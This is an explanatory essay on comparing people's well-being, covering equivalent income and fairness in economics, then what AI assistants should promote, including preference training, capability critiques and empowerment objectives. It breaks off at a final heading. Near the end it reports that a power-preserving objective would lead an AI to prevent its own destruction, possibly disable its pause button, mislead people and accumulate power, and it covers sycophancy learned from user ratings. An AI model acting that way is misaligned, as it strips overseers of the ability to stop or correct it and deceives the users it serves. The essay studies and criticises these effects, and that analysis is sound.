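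Kaplow and Shavell agreed, but replied that the point was irrelevant to their purpose. They argued that people who want punishments to fit the crime want that to count within their own society, and would not be satisfied if each society considered only utilities but combined them by its own formula. This is a fair answer for punishment or merit, and equally for an index of capabilities with the same weights for everyone. But it does not apply to someone who wants to compare people's shares of resources while respecting each person's own priorities.

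### Arneson's dilemma

Arneson's 1990 dilemma implies that no index can both respect people's own preferences and avoid welfarism. An index with the same weights for everyone is *perfectionist*, meaning here that it ignores those preferences, and one with personal weights seems to lead back to welfarism. Roemer replied in 1996 that an index might agree with each person's ranking of bundles without being calculable from welfare levels, but he gave no example.

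Fleurbaey found out exactly when the dilemma holds. His index compares people by their bundles and their utility functions, and he considers three conditions:

- **Own preferences:** A person is equally well off with any two bundles that she finds equally good.
- **Ordinality:** Only the way people rank bundles matters, not the size of their utility numbers.
- **Independence:** The only utility that matters is what a person gets from the bundle she has, not what she would get from others. Two people with the same bundle and the same utility are therefore equally well off.

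An index that meets all three conditions is useless because it rates everyone as equally well off whatever they have, leaving aside people with nothing. The evaluator has to drop at least one condition.

Suppose an index satisfies ordinality and independence. Ida and Jan each have the bundle (4, 1), which is worth 13 to Ida and 7 to Jan. Under ordinality the size of the numbers does not matter, so we can multiply all of Jan's by 13/7, which makes his bundle worth 13 too. By independence, the two are then equally well off. The same reasoning applies to any two people with the same bundle, so their preferences make no difference and the index is perfectionist.

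Suppose instead that she keeps independence and respects people's own preferences. Ida has (4, 1) and Jan has (1, 4), each worth 13 to its holder. Imagine a third person, Kim, who values a bundle at 2.6 times the number of units in it, so both bundles are worth 13 to her.

1. By independence, Ida with (4, 1) is as well off as Kim with (4, 1).
2. Kim finds the two bundles equally good, so she is as well off with (1, 4).
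3. By independence, Kim with (1, 4) is as well off as Jan with (1, 4).

Ida and Jan are therefore equally well off, simply because their utilities are equal. Fleurbaey proved that a similar chain connects any two people with the same utility, so the index is welfarist.

Both arguments assume independence. An evaluator who drops it can use the rest of each person's *indifference curves*, which show the bundles the person finds equally good. Suppose there are 12 units of each good, and Ida gets (2, 7) while Jan gets (10, 5), so neither has more of both. Ida likes an equal share, (6, 6), better than her own bundle (utility 24 against 13), while Jan likes it slightly less than his (24 against 25). This seems a good reason to say that Ida is worse off. It does not depend on the size of anyone's utility numbers, since multiplying all of Ida's by 100 would change nothing. Independence excludes this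 reason because nobody has the bundle (6, 6), yet the comparison seems relevant to whether people have received a fair share.

Dropping independence also preserves part of the idea that having more makes a person better off. The evaluator can restrict this idea to bundles with the goods in one fixed proportion, such as (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Everyone who wants more of both goods ranks these bundles in the same order, so no cycle can arise. Fleurbaey proved that a continuous index that does this and respects people's own preferences must satisfy ordinality and violate independence, so it cannot be welfarist. Such an index can value any other bundle by the fixed-proportion bundle that its holder likes equally well, much as equivalent income does with money. The evaluator still has to choose the proportion, and that choice can affect who counts as worse off.

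## Equivalent income, 1978–2026

In 1978 the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler proposed a way to compare people's shares that respects their own priorities without measuring their satisfaction. The evaluator picks a reference bundle, such as all the goods to be divided, and finds what fraction of it each person considers just as good as what she has.

In the last example, there are 12 units of each of two goods. Ida has (2, 7), which she values at 13, and Jan has (10, 5), which he values at 25. Each values the whole stock, (12, 12), at 48. Ida's bundle is therefore as good to her as 27% of the whole stock, and Jan's is as good to him as 52%, so Ida is worse off.

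A division is *egalitarian-equivalent* if this fraction is the same for everyone. If Ida gets all of the first good and Jan all of the second, each has a bundle worth 36, which is as good as 75% of everything. The fractions add up to more than 100% because each person has the good they prefer.

The result depends on the reference bundle. If it contained only the second good, Ida would consider 13 units as good as her original bundle and Jan only 8.3 units as good as his, so Jan would count as worse off. But there is a special reason to use the total stock as the reference when people have equal claims to it, because anyone whose fraction is below 50%, as Ida's is, would rather have an equal split.

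### Income in good health

*Equivalent income* applies the same idea to money and the rest of life. It is the income that, with everything else at a fixed reference level, a person would find as good as her actual situation. If y is her income, h her health and h̃ the reference level of health, her equivalent income y* satisfies

(y, h) ~ (y*, h̃),

where ~ means that she is indifferent between the two. If the reference is good health, y* is her income minus the most she would pay to be well.

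Suppose A and C each have an income of 30 and poor health. A would give up 10 of that income to be well, and C would give up only 2. B has an income of 24 and good health, and would be equally content with an income of 27 and poor health.

| Person | Income | Health | Equivalent income, good health as reference | Equivalent income, poor health as reference |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| A | 30 | Poor | 20 | 30 |
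| B | 24 | Good | 24 | 27 |
| C | 30 | Poor | 28 | 30 |

With good health as the reference, A is worst off, although B has the lowest income. An index with fixed weights would rate A and C equally, since they have the same income and health. Equivalent income ranks A below C because A minds her illness more. The measure does not depend on how cheerful any of them is.

With poor health as the reference, A and C keep their 30 and B becomes the worst off. Nobody's situation or preferences have changed.

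### Justifying the reference

*Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income* (Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of reference as an ethical matter that data cannot settle. The usual argument for using good health as the reference comes from Fleurbaey and the economist Erik Schokkaert, and is explained in *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq, 2021). If everybody were healthy, an evaluator could reasonably compare people by income alone, however much they cared about health. When people are ill, their preferences matter, because the same illness burdens some more than others.

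Suppose doctors cure both A and C, who still have 30 each. A cares more about health, but now that both are healthy, this no longer gives her a greater complaint than C. With good health as the reference, the two are equally well off. With poor health as the reference, A counts as better off than C, because she would need more money to accept being ill again. Under that same reference, they counted as equally well off while both were ill, even though A would have given up five times as much as C to recover. This is a strong case for using good health as the reference.

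Equivalent income also handles disability better than a fixed index does. If Ana would give up no income to be able to walk, her equivalent income equals her actual income, whatever other people think of life in a wheelchair.

Other parts of life lack such an obvious reference. Fleurbaey and colleagues used having a job as the reference for employment, but found it harder to choose one for housing and used the median quality. More leisure or company is not always better, and people want different amounts, so some economists use each person's own ideal as her reference. An evaluator with no good argument for one reference level can at least check whether the same people are worst off under several.

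### Fairness and the bias towards the rich

In *A Theory of Fairness and Social Welfare* (2011), Fleurbaey and the economist François Maniquet did not start from an index. They stated principles of fairness and looked for rankings of whole societies that satisfy them. For income and health, such principles might be:

- The ranking satisfies the Pareto principle.
- If two people are healthy, moving income from the richer to the poorer is an improvement, whatever their preferences, as long as the giver stays richer.
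- The same is true of two people who are equally ill and have the same preferences.
- The ranking of two states depends only on which situations people find as good as their own in each state, not on how satisfied they are.

The second principle points to good health as the reference. The third restricts how an evaluator can combine people's equivalent incomes, as an invented example shows. Two people have the same preferences and the same illness, and this is how they would trade income for health:

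| Income when ill | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Equivalent income | 12 | 16 | 22 | 30 |

One of them has 50 and the other 20. If the richer gives the poorer 10, their equivalent incomes change from 30 and 12 to 22 and 16. The total falls from 42 to 38, so an evaluator who added up equivalent incomes would reject the transfer. She would also reject it if she added up the square roots of equivalent incomes, which gives low equivalent incomes more weight. Leximin approves it because the lowest equivalent income rises. A rule that gives the worst-off person a larger but still limited weight would approve this transfer, but would reject a similar one that raised the poorer person's equivalent income too little.

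Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson raised this problem in 1988 against a related money measure of well-being and concluded that the whole approach was flawed. Fleurbaey and Maniquet took it as a reason to use maximin or leximin. In 2018 Kristof Bosmans, Koen Decancq and Erwin Ooghe questioned whether every transfer from rich to poor is an improvement, since it may take goods from someone who values them a lot and give them to someone who gets little from them. This reply will appeal to people who, like Sen, find leximin too extreme. But it means accepting that the transfer in the example may be wrong, even though the only difference between the two people is that one has two and a half times as much money.

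The objection that willingness to pay favours people who can pay more is a fair criticism of ordinary cost–benefit analysis, which adds up what people would pay for a treatment. Equivalent income instead subtracts the payment from income, so a person who would pay a lot to be well counts as worse off than her income suggests. *Equivalent income and fair evaluation of health care*, by Fleurbaey, Luchini and colleagues, uses equivalent income to set weights for cost–benefit analysis, which can then give more importance to benefits for people who are badly off in income and health together.

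### Finding out what people prefer

Economists can infer some preferences from behaviour, such as how many hours people choose to work at a given wage. But few people choose their state of health, so researchers mostly rely on surveys.

The simplest method is to ask people directly. In the pilot survey by Fleurbaey and colleagues, 542 people in and around Marseille said whether they would have preferred a lower income over the past year without any of their health problems. Those who said yes then chose how much income they would have given up, from a list ranging from €0 to more than €1,500 a month. Subtracting this amount from a person's income gives her equivalent income.

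About 20% refused to answer the question about the amount or did not know. 20% of 435 respondents said they would not have given up any income to avoid their health problems. Some may have cared little about those problems, while others may have rejected the idea of paying for health. In a smaller study of 52 people, some found it odd to imagine spending less once they were well, since better health would let them do more.

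Stated amounts can also differ from what people would really pay. Da Costa and colleagues report that in recent reviews, mostly of environmental studies, hypothetical payments were on average about twice the real ones, with a median ratio of 1.4. For health, however, stated amounts may be too low. The value of preventing one death averages $10.3 million in surveys, compared with $13.5 million in studies of actual behaviour.

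Decancq and Nys (2021) made the task easier by asking people to choose between two lives. Suppose A, who has 30 and is ill, does not know that her equivalent income is 20. She is first offered good health with half her income, 15. She prefers her own life, so the next offer is 22.5, which she accepts. She then turns down 18.75. Her three choices show that her equivalent income lies between 18.75 and 22.5.

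The third method uses ordinary surveys of life satisfaction. Researchers estimate how satisfaction varies with income and health, for example with the equation

satisfaction = a + b × ln(income) + c × health,

where health is 1 if good and 0 if poor. If b is 0.5 and c is 0.2, good health adds as much satisfaction as a rise of about 49% in income. The equivalent income of someone who is ill and has 30 is then 30 × e^(−0.2/0.5), or about 20.

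The constant a does not appear in this result. If a cheerful person always scores two points higher than a gloomy one, but both gain equally from income and from health, they have the same equivalent income. Researchers can therefore use satisfaction scores to learn how people trade one thing for another without using the scores to measure how well off people are. An Icelander and a Sierra Leonean who are equally satisfied can still have very different equivalent incomes.

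The method assumes that if a person used the scale in the same way for two lives, she would score one higher than the other exactly when she prefers it. Nobody can test this directly. Some variables also affect scores in two ways. Education may be part of a good life, but it may also raise people's expectations and so lower their scores, and a survey taken at one time cannot separate the two effects.

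Errors in the estimated effect of income can change equivalent income substantially. If people report their incomes inaccurately, researchers may estimate b as 0.25 instead of 0.5, which would lower the equivalent income in the example from 20 to 13.5. Several comparisons have found that satisfaction data imply much higher willingness to pay than direct questions do. The equation also gives the average preferences of a group, such as older women, not those of each person. If A and C belong to the same group, it assigns them the same equivalent income, although the difference between them was a main reason for using this measure.

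### Who is worst off in Germany and Russia

Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, applied five measures of well-being to 14,027 people aged 25 or over in a 2010 German survey. The measures were income; a composite index of income, health and employment; life satisfaction; equivalent income; and a utility measure that also reflects attitudes to risk. For equivalent income, the reference was perfect health and not being unemployed.

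The comparison covers the bottom 9.2% on each measure, because 9.2% of people rated their satisfaction at 4 or less out of 10. The table gives averages for each group, with income adjusted for household size.

| Worst off by | Monthly income | Health (0–100) | Unemployed | Age |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Income | €619 | 71 | 33% | 54 |
| Composite index | €980 | 59 | 70% | 53 |
| Life satisfaction | €1,317 | 58 | 17% | 55 |
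| Equivalent income | €1,125 | 37 | 24% | 63 |
| Utility with risk | €1,166 | 37 | 22% | 63 |
| Whole sample | €1,705 | 76 | 6% | 54 |

Only 0.87% of people were among the worst off on all five measures, while 24% were among the worst off on at least one. Just 2% were in the bottom group for both income and satisfaction. A government trying to help the worst off would therefore mainly help poor and often unemployed people under one measure and sick pensioners under another.

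Some of this disagreement comes from how the measures were constructed. A statistical procedure set the composite index's weights at 0.35 for employment and 0.24 for health, so losing a job lowered a person's score more than falling from perfect health to the worst health on the scale. Equivalent income used preferences estimated from satisfaction scores, and these preferences differed only by sex, age group and whether people lived with a partner. The study is good evidence that the choice of measure matters, but weaker evidence about which individuals have the lowest equivalent incomes.

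Russian data show a similar pattern. Fleurbaey and colleagues estimated preferences from the answers of 5,340 people in 2000 and found that health mattered more to older and more educated people. The fifth of the population with the lowest equivalent incomes had an average age of 60, compared with 48 for the fifth who spent least and 47 for the least satisfied fifth. They were in worse health than either group. Compared with the lowest spenders, they spent almost twice as much and the least satisfied spent three times as much. The rank correlation between equivalent income and satisfaction was only 0.33.

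The panel study *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (2015) used Russian data from 1995 to 2003 and again found that spending, satisfaction and equivalent income identify different groups as worst off. It covered health, housing and unpaid wages as well as income. By following the same people over time, researchers can remove lasting differences in how people use the satisfaction scale.

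Romina Boarini and colleagues (2022) included life expectancy and unemployment in equivalent income and found that living standards fell much more than GDP per person did in the recession that began in 2008.

### Unstable and adapted preferences

All of these methods assume that people already have preferences before they are surveyed. Psychologists and behavioural economists have gathered evidence that people often form their preferences while answering, and that the wording of a question or the first figure they see can influence the result. When Decancq and Nys surveyed 2,575 Americans about income and health, 17.5% made choices that were inconsistent or that favoured a life with less of one and no more of the other.

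Preferences may also change over time. In one study, 154 older adults rated descriptions of possible lives in five rounds between May and December 2020. In six of ten comparisons, the researchers could not reject the hypothesis that the weights people gave to different parts of life had stayed the same. This is moderately reassuring, given that the study took place during a pandemic.

An evaluator can respond by recording a range instead of a single figure. If A is sure only that her equivalent income lies between 18 and 23, she is still worse off than B, whose equivalent income is 24. If A's range is 18 to 26, the two cannot be ranked. Santiago Burone and Decancq (2023) tested this approach on a representative sample of 2,048 people in the Netherlands, with health and social contact as the two reference dimensions. People with precise preferences gave similar answers to direct questions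 and to choices between lives. Those with less complete preferences were less consistent, so an exact figure would overstate what is known about their equivalent incomes.

Da Costa and colleagues recommend surveys that help people think through their preferences before stating them. The answers might be more considered, but the researchers' help could also influence them.

Adaptation to deprivation is a harder problem. If A has been ill so long that she no longer hopes to recover, she may say she would give up only 2 to be well. Her equivalent income then rises from 20 to 28, and B becomes the worst off.

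Adler and Decancq would use "laundered" preferences, the ones people would have if they were well informed and reasoned consistently. As with Brandt's therapy, this works best for factual mistakes, such as not knowing that a disease is treatable. Decancq and Neumann suggest that replacing individual preferences with a group's average also removes some idiosyncrasies. But if everyone in a village has given up hope of good health care, the average will reflect that.

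### Should attitudes to risk count?

The legal scholar Matthew Adler accepts that a measure of well-being should respect preferences but thinks it should take into account preferences between gambles. Following Harsanyi, he represents each person's choices under risk by a utility function. To compare people, he suggests choosing a low and a high situation, treating everyone as equally well off within each, and setting everyone's utility at 0 in the low one and 1 in the high one.

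Suppose Dan and Eva both have an income of 40 and good health. The low and high situations are incomes of 0 and 100, also in good health. Dan finds his income as good as a 60% chance of 100 and otherwise nothing, while Eva, who is less cautious, finds hers as good as a 40% chance of 100. Dan's utility is 0.6 and Eva's is 0.4, so Adler's method rates Eva as worse off, although both have an equivalent income of 40.

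Adler's argument for this starts from the fact that people constantly have to judge which risks are in their interest. He thinks a theory of well-being should help them do this and meet two conditions. It should respect each person's own ranking of gambles, and it should rank two gambles as equally good if they offer the same chances of the same levels of well-being.

Suppose well-being depends only on equivalent income. Then 40 for certain is as good for Dan as it is for Eva, and an even chance of 100 or nothing is also as good for him as it is for her. But Dan prefers the certain 40 and Eva prefers the gamble. By the first condition, the certain 40 must be better than the gamble for him and worse than the gamble for her. This contradicts the second condition, so no measure that ignores attitudes to risk can meet both conditions.

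Fleurbaey and other defenders of equivalent income reply that an evaluator who compares people's actual lives is comparing outcomes, in which no risk remains. Dan and Eva have the same income and health and would rank all certain outcomes the same way, so it is hard to see why Eva's willingness to gamble should give her a stronger claim to help. This reply is convincing for comparisons made after the event, but less so for policies whose results are uncertain, where the evaluator has to consider how people view the risks they face. Adler's method also faces the problem of the reference, because someone has to choose the low and high situations.

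The practical difference may be small in some cases. In the German study, 7.4% of people were among the worst off under both methods, out of a possible 9.2%. But the survey had no data on choices between gambles, so Decancq and Neumann split people in half by their stated willingness to take risks and assumed a degree of caution for the more cautious half. Schokkaert and Decancq later compared the two methods using Russian data from 1995 to 2005 and found some substantial differences in the results on whether the country had made social progress.

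## What AI assistants should promote for their users, 2016–2026

Developers of AI assistants must decide which of many possible answers to a request serves the user best. Since about 2016, they have relied mostly on estimates of what people prefer, as economists do when they estimate equivalent income from how people would trade money for health. Some critics have raised objections similar to those of Rawls and Sen, and a few have proposed that assistants should instead expand what people are able to do.

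### Training on preferences

In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues described the *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot pursue a reward that only the person knows, so the robot has to infer it from the person's behaviour. A year later, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained AI systems by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they preferred. Developers then applied this method, *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, to language models.

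1. People compare pairs of answers to the same request.
2. Developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a score r. It usually assumes that the chance of someone preferring answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the chance is 73%.
3. They train the assistant to give answers with high scores.

Training an assistant on a reward learned from people's preferences resembles welfarism because a single number determines which answer is better. If two answers have the same score, training treats them as equally good, even if one teaches the user something and the other flatters her. Training also raises the average score, so a large gain on one request can offset a loss on another, as in a utilitarian sum. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, pointed out this likeness to utilitarianism and thought it would be harder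 to build rights into a system that learns by maximising a reward.

Training on raters' judgments only partly resembles welfarism. Raters often follow written guidelines, and they usually judge how well an answer does its job, not how much better off it makes them, so they can mark down a pleasant lie. Welfarism more closely describes systems that learn from users' own thumbs-up ratings. Some developers also have a model criticise and revise its answers according to written principles, which can include considerations other than preference.

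### The first critics

Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six things an assistant could follow. This table uses an invented example of a student who tells an assistant to write her essay.

| Target | What the assistant would do |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Write an essay, taking her words literally |
| Expressed intentions | Write the kind of essay she evidently means |
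| Revealed preferences | Do what her past choices suggest she prefers |
| Informed preferences | Do what she would want if she were rational and knew how this would affect her exam |
| Interests | Do what is best for her, perhaps by teaching her to write it |
| Values | Do what is morally right, which includes asking whether she is cheating |

Gabriel saw three problems with revealed preferences. People sometimes prefer things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. And, as Sen had argued, people who have had few opportunities may want less, so an assistant that learned from their choices could perpetuate discrimination. Using informed preferences instead would correct mistakes about facts, but a well-informed person can still want to hurt someone.

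He thought interests were a better target, and cited the capability approach as evidence that people broadly agree on what makes a life go well. But an action, such as theft, can be in someone's interest and still be wrong. He concluded that assistants should follow moral principles chosen by a procedure that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise four assumptions behind the standard approach: that people act roughly to satisfy their preferences, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, that an assistant should satisfy its user's preferences, and that an assistant with many users should satisfy their combined preferences. They accept reward models for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people are usually willing to weigh time against comfort. They see two difficulties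 for an assistant that helps someone over many years: the user may have no settled ranking of very different values, and the user's preferences will change.

If a user's preferences change because she learns something, the assistant can aim for what she would want once informed. But if she comes to want less because of an addiction or an oppressive home, her later preferences are no better informed than her earlier ones, so full information does not settle which the assistant should serve. Serving whatever she wants now could also reward the assistant for changing her wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that assistants follow standards for their role, negotiated by the people affected.

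Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that a person's choice does not show why they made it. A man might put his career before his family out of ambition or because of social pressure. Economists have suggested ignoring choices made under distorting conditions such as addiction, but then someone has to decide which conditions distort a choice. Welfarists who corrected adapted preferences faced the same difficulty.

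### When an AI system benefits someone

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) turn Sen's model into a test of whether an AI system benefits a person. They pick out two groups from all the lives open to her. The first contains the lives in which she has at least a minimum level of every basic capability on Nussbaum's list. The second contains the lives that are best by her own considered values. They don't combine these values into one score, so a life is among the best if no other is at least as good in every respect and better in some.

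An AI system may affect a user only if it meets two conditions. If she could reach all the minimums before, she must still be able to. And for each of the best lives she could have led before, she must still be able to lead one that is at least as good in every respect.

In an invented example, Sofia judges lives by career and family. She can have a life that scores 8 on career and 3 on family, or one that scores 3 on career and 8 on family. All the lives in the table meet the minimums.

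| Effect of the AI system | Lives open to Sofia | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a worse life | (8, 3), (3, 8), (2, 2) | At most a weak benefit |
| Makes her job easier | (9, 3), (3, 8) | A meaningful benefit |
| Improves her career but takes up her evenings | (10, 4) | Not permissible |

Even if Sofia would have chosen the career anyway and is delighted with the third system, the system still fails because it removes the family life without offering anything as good for her family. London and Heidari thus protect good options that a person does not choose, but they give little weight to trivial ones. A speaker that plays music on request is only a weak benefit to most people, since they could already play music on their phones.

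They allow some paternalism. If a man absorbed in conversation boards the wrong train, his friend may pull him off, provided she knows where he wants to go, he does not realise his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and she uses no more force than the situation justifies. An assistant that talks to its user can nearly always tell the user about a mistake, so it would rarely meet these conditions.

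The benefit also depends on a person's surroundings. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves (2025) recommend that auditors of medical AI look at conversion factors, because a tool may help some patients and not others. A bicycle, similarly, is useful in the Netherlands but not in a desert.

London and Heidari do not intend developers to automate their test. Somebody has to set the minimums and find out what the person values, so the test is better suited to judging a product than to training one.

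### Measuring influence

An *empowerment objective* rewards an AI system for keeping many goals within people's reach, so developers do not need to know which goal a person has. The idea comes from a 2005 paper by Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, who measured how much an agent's actions influence what happens next:

H(S) − H(S|A).

H(S) is the uncertainty about the later state of the world, and H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the agent's action. Empowerment is the highest value that H(S) − H(S|A) can reach under any way of choosing actions.

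Someone facing four doors that lead to four different rooms has an empowerment of log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If all four doors lead to the same room, she has 0 bits. She also has 0 bits if each door leads to a random room, because her choice of door doesn't affect where she ends up.

When the result of every action is certain, this measure ranks situations by the number of results a person can bring about, so it shares the weaknesses of counting options. It also doesn't account for people's mistakes, and it applies to only one person at a time.

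### Heitzig and Potham's formula

In August 2026 Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, published *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*. The paper proposes a measure meant to overcome these limits and builds it in three steps.

1. *Capability for one goal.* A goal is a condition a person might want the world to meet. C is 1 if the world already meets it. Otherwise C is the expected value of C one step later, multiplied by a number γ slightly below 1. C is therefore the chance that she attains the goal, discounted for delay.
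2. *Individual power.* I = log₂ Σ C^ζ, where the sum covers all her possible goals and ζ is greater than 1.
3. *Power of the group.* P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), where the sum covers all people and ξ is greater than 0.

Suppose Maya is at home, and her possible goals are to be at home, at the clinic or at the library. The only bus of the day has an 80% chance of running, and it can take her to the clinic or the library in one step. If γ is 0.9, C is 1 for being at home and 0.72 for each of the other two goals. With ζ = 2, her power is log₂(1 + 0.52 + 0.52), or 1.03 bits. An AI system that made sure the bus ran would raise her power to 1.39 bits, even if it didn't know where she wanted to go.

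Heitzig and Potham derive the formula for I from axioms. Under these axioms, a goal that a person cannot attain adds nothing to her power, and all goals count alike, so only the values of C matter. Reliable control must also count for more than unreliable control, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. They suggest ζ = 2. Someone who can attain either of two goals for certain then has 1 bit, while someone with a 50% chance of attaining whichever of four goals she chooses has 0 bits, since 4 × (½)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The logarithm comes from an axiom that power over independent parts of life adds up. A person who can choose among three jobs and, separately, among four homes has 12 combinations, and the logarithm turns this multiplication into a sum.

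For the group, they require that moving power from a more powerful person to a less powerful one is an improvement, and that adding an all-powerful person makes no difference. With ξ = 1 and goals that people can attain for certain, each person adds 1 divided by her number of goals to the sum, and a smaller sum means a higher P.

| Attainable goals | Individual power | Sum | P |
|---|---|---:|---:|
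| 2 and 2 | 1 bit and 1 bit | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 8 | 0 bits and 3 bits | 1.125 | −0.17 |

The equal case ranks higher, although the unequal one has more goals in total (9 against 4) and more bits (3 against 2). Even if the second person had a million goals, P would stay below 0, because the first person alone adds 1 to the sum. But gains to enough other people can outweigh one person's loss. If three people have two goals each, the sum is 1.5. If one of them loses a goal and the other two rise to five each, the sum falls to 1.4, so the change counts as an improvement, whereas under leximin it would count as a worsening. As ξ grows, the least powerful get more protection and the ranking approaches maximin.

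Suppose the person who can attain only one goal wants exactly that goal, and the other person also gets what he wants. A measure of satisfaction then shows no loss in the unequal case, even if her preferences are adaptive and she wants only that goal because she has given up on the rest. Heitzig and Potham instead count what she could attain if she wanted something else.

Their full objective also combines P over time and across uncertain futures, with extra weight on periods and outcomes in which people have little power. The AI system favours actions that score well on this objective but does not always take the highest-scoring one, as a precaution against errors in the measure.

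### Predicted behaviour and admitted drawbacks

Heitzig and Potham worked out that, in simple situations, such a system would limit the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. If β measures how reliably a person picks what she wants, the best number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1). With β = 2 and ζ = 2, this is about six.

| Options offered | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Her power |
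|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 bits |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 bits |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 bits |

The system would also ask for confirmation before doing something irreversible. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If the system obeys at once, C is 0.89 for whichever of two actions she wants. Asking for confirmation once raises C to 0.964. Asking a second time lowers it to 0.958, because the added delay reduces C more than the extra check increases it, so the best policy is to ask once and then obey.

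The system would make binding commitments about how it will respond to commands, because people can plan better when they know what it will do. It would usually divide resources about equally, except when power rises much faster than resources, so that one large share gives far more power than two small ones.

Some of the other predictions are less attractive. The system would usually prevent people from destroying it, since they would permanently lose its help. It might also disable its pause button. In one calculation, where its help raises a person's power from 90 to 100 bits, it leaves the button working only if it expects her to press it less than about one time in 11. It might mislead people about how others will behave if false beliefs would help them coordinate. It could also gain more power for itself than it gives to people, for example by making discoveries that only it understands.

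Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether all of these effects are undesirable, because they occur only when they increase human power as the system measures it. This defence is weakest for the pause button, because people need to be able to stop a system in case its measure of power or its model of the world is wrong.

They admit a further problem with the list of possible goals. If it includes many versions of one goal and only one version of another, the first goal counts for more, just as a red car and a blue car can count as two separate options in the theory of freedom of choice. They suggest treating every possible state of the world as a goal, which removes the need for a separate list but makes the result depend on how finely the system describes the world.

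### Tests of empowerment objectives

The 2026 paper contains no experiments, but an earlier version does. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, put a robot and a simulated person in a small grid, with a locked door between the person and her destination. The robot was not told where she wanted to go, and treated every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way. The experiment confirms that the objective can produce useful help without knowing the person's aims, at least in a small simulation with one person. It does not test how the system would share power between people.

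Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. They reasoned that a programmer has little influence while she types predictable code and more when she reaches a real decision. They therefore trained an assistant on existing programs, without needing ratings, to write only as far as another language model could predict the text with enough confidence.

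In tests with a simulated programmer, the assistant raised the success rate on hard problems by an average of 192% over a conventionally trained baseline. In a small study of 18 people, 78% preferred the new assistant to a strong alternative. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the accepted text.

In this study, the programmers preferred the assistant trained to empower them. But Ellis and colleagues measured preferences and success at the task, not what the programmers could do afterwards, so the study cannot show whether the assistant preserved their skills.

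Helping one person can also reduce what others are able to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a manager's scheduling assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms, leaving colleagues with fewer times to meet. They built grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes, and trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over later states. They then compared the bystander's influence with its level under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random.

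The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the randomly generated worlds, depending on the assistant's abilities and how Yang and colleagues defined its objective. More capable assistants did not always do more damage. Training the assistant to empower both people helped the bystander in 52% of 106 layouts, but lowered the user's reward. The simulated people never adapted to the assistant, whereas real colleagues would probably complain or book earlier. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about real offices, but the simulations show that an assistant can harm bystanders without being told to.

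### When users like help that weakens them

Several studies have found that people approve of answers that may leave them worse at judging or acting for themselves. For *Who's in Charge?* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and elsewhere used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude. They looked for cases in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, replace her value judgements with its own, or lead her to act against her values. In one example, the assistant writes a whole message to the user's partner, and the user seems to send it unchanged. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in discussions of relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects.

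The study identified a risk of disempowerment but did not prove harm, and ratings come only from users who choose to give them. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by Myra Cheng and colleagues, provides firmer evidence about cause. It describes an experiment with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their lives with an AI. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated these answers better, trusted the AI more, and were more willing to use it again.

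Training on users' ratings can make an assistant more flattering. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users found it too agreeable, although early users had seemed to like it. *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the influence of the reward that had kept flattery in check.

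AI help can also weaken skills. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports an experiment on maths practice with nearly a thousand Turkish high-school students. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better in practice than those with none, but 17% worse in a later exam taken without it. They did not think they had learned less, so asking them would not have revealed the loss. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and largely avoided the harm. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those who could not.

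Whether these are losses of capability depends on whether people can count on the AI. A student who will always have the chatbot can still solve the problems with its help, much as most adults can do long division only with a calculator. But the company may raise its prices, or the service may fail. Someone who cannot do the work herself also may not notice when the chatbot's answers are wrong. London and Heidari warn that relying on an AI system for something important makes its faults more dangerous. Heitzig and Potham's measure does not by itself discourage dependence, so they suggest making the system assume that it might stop working at any time.

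### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their assistants

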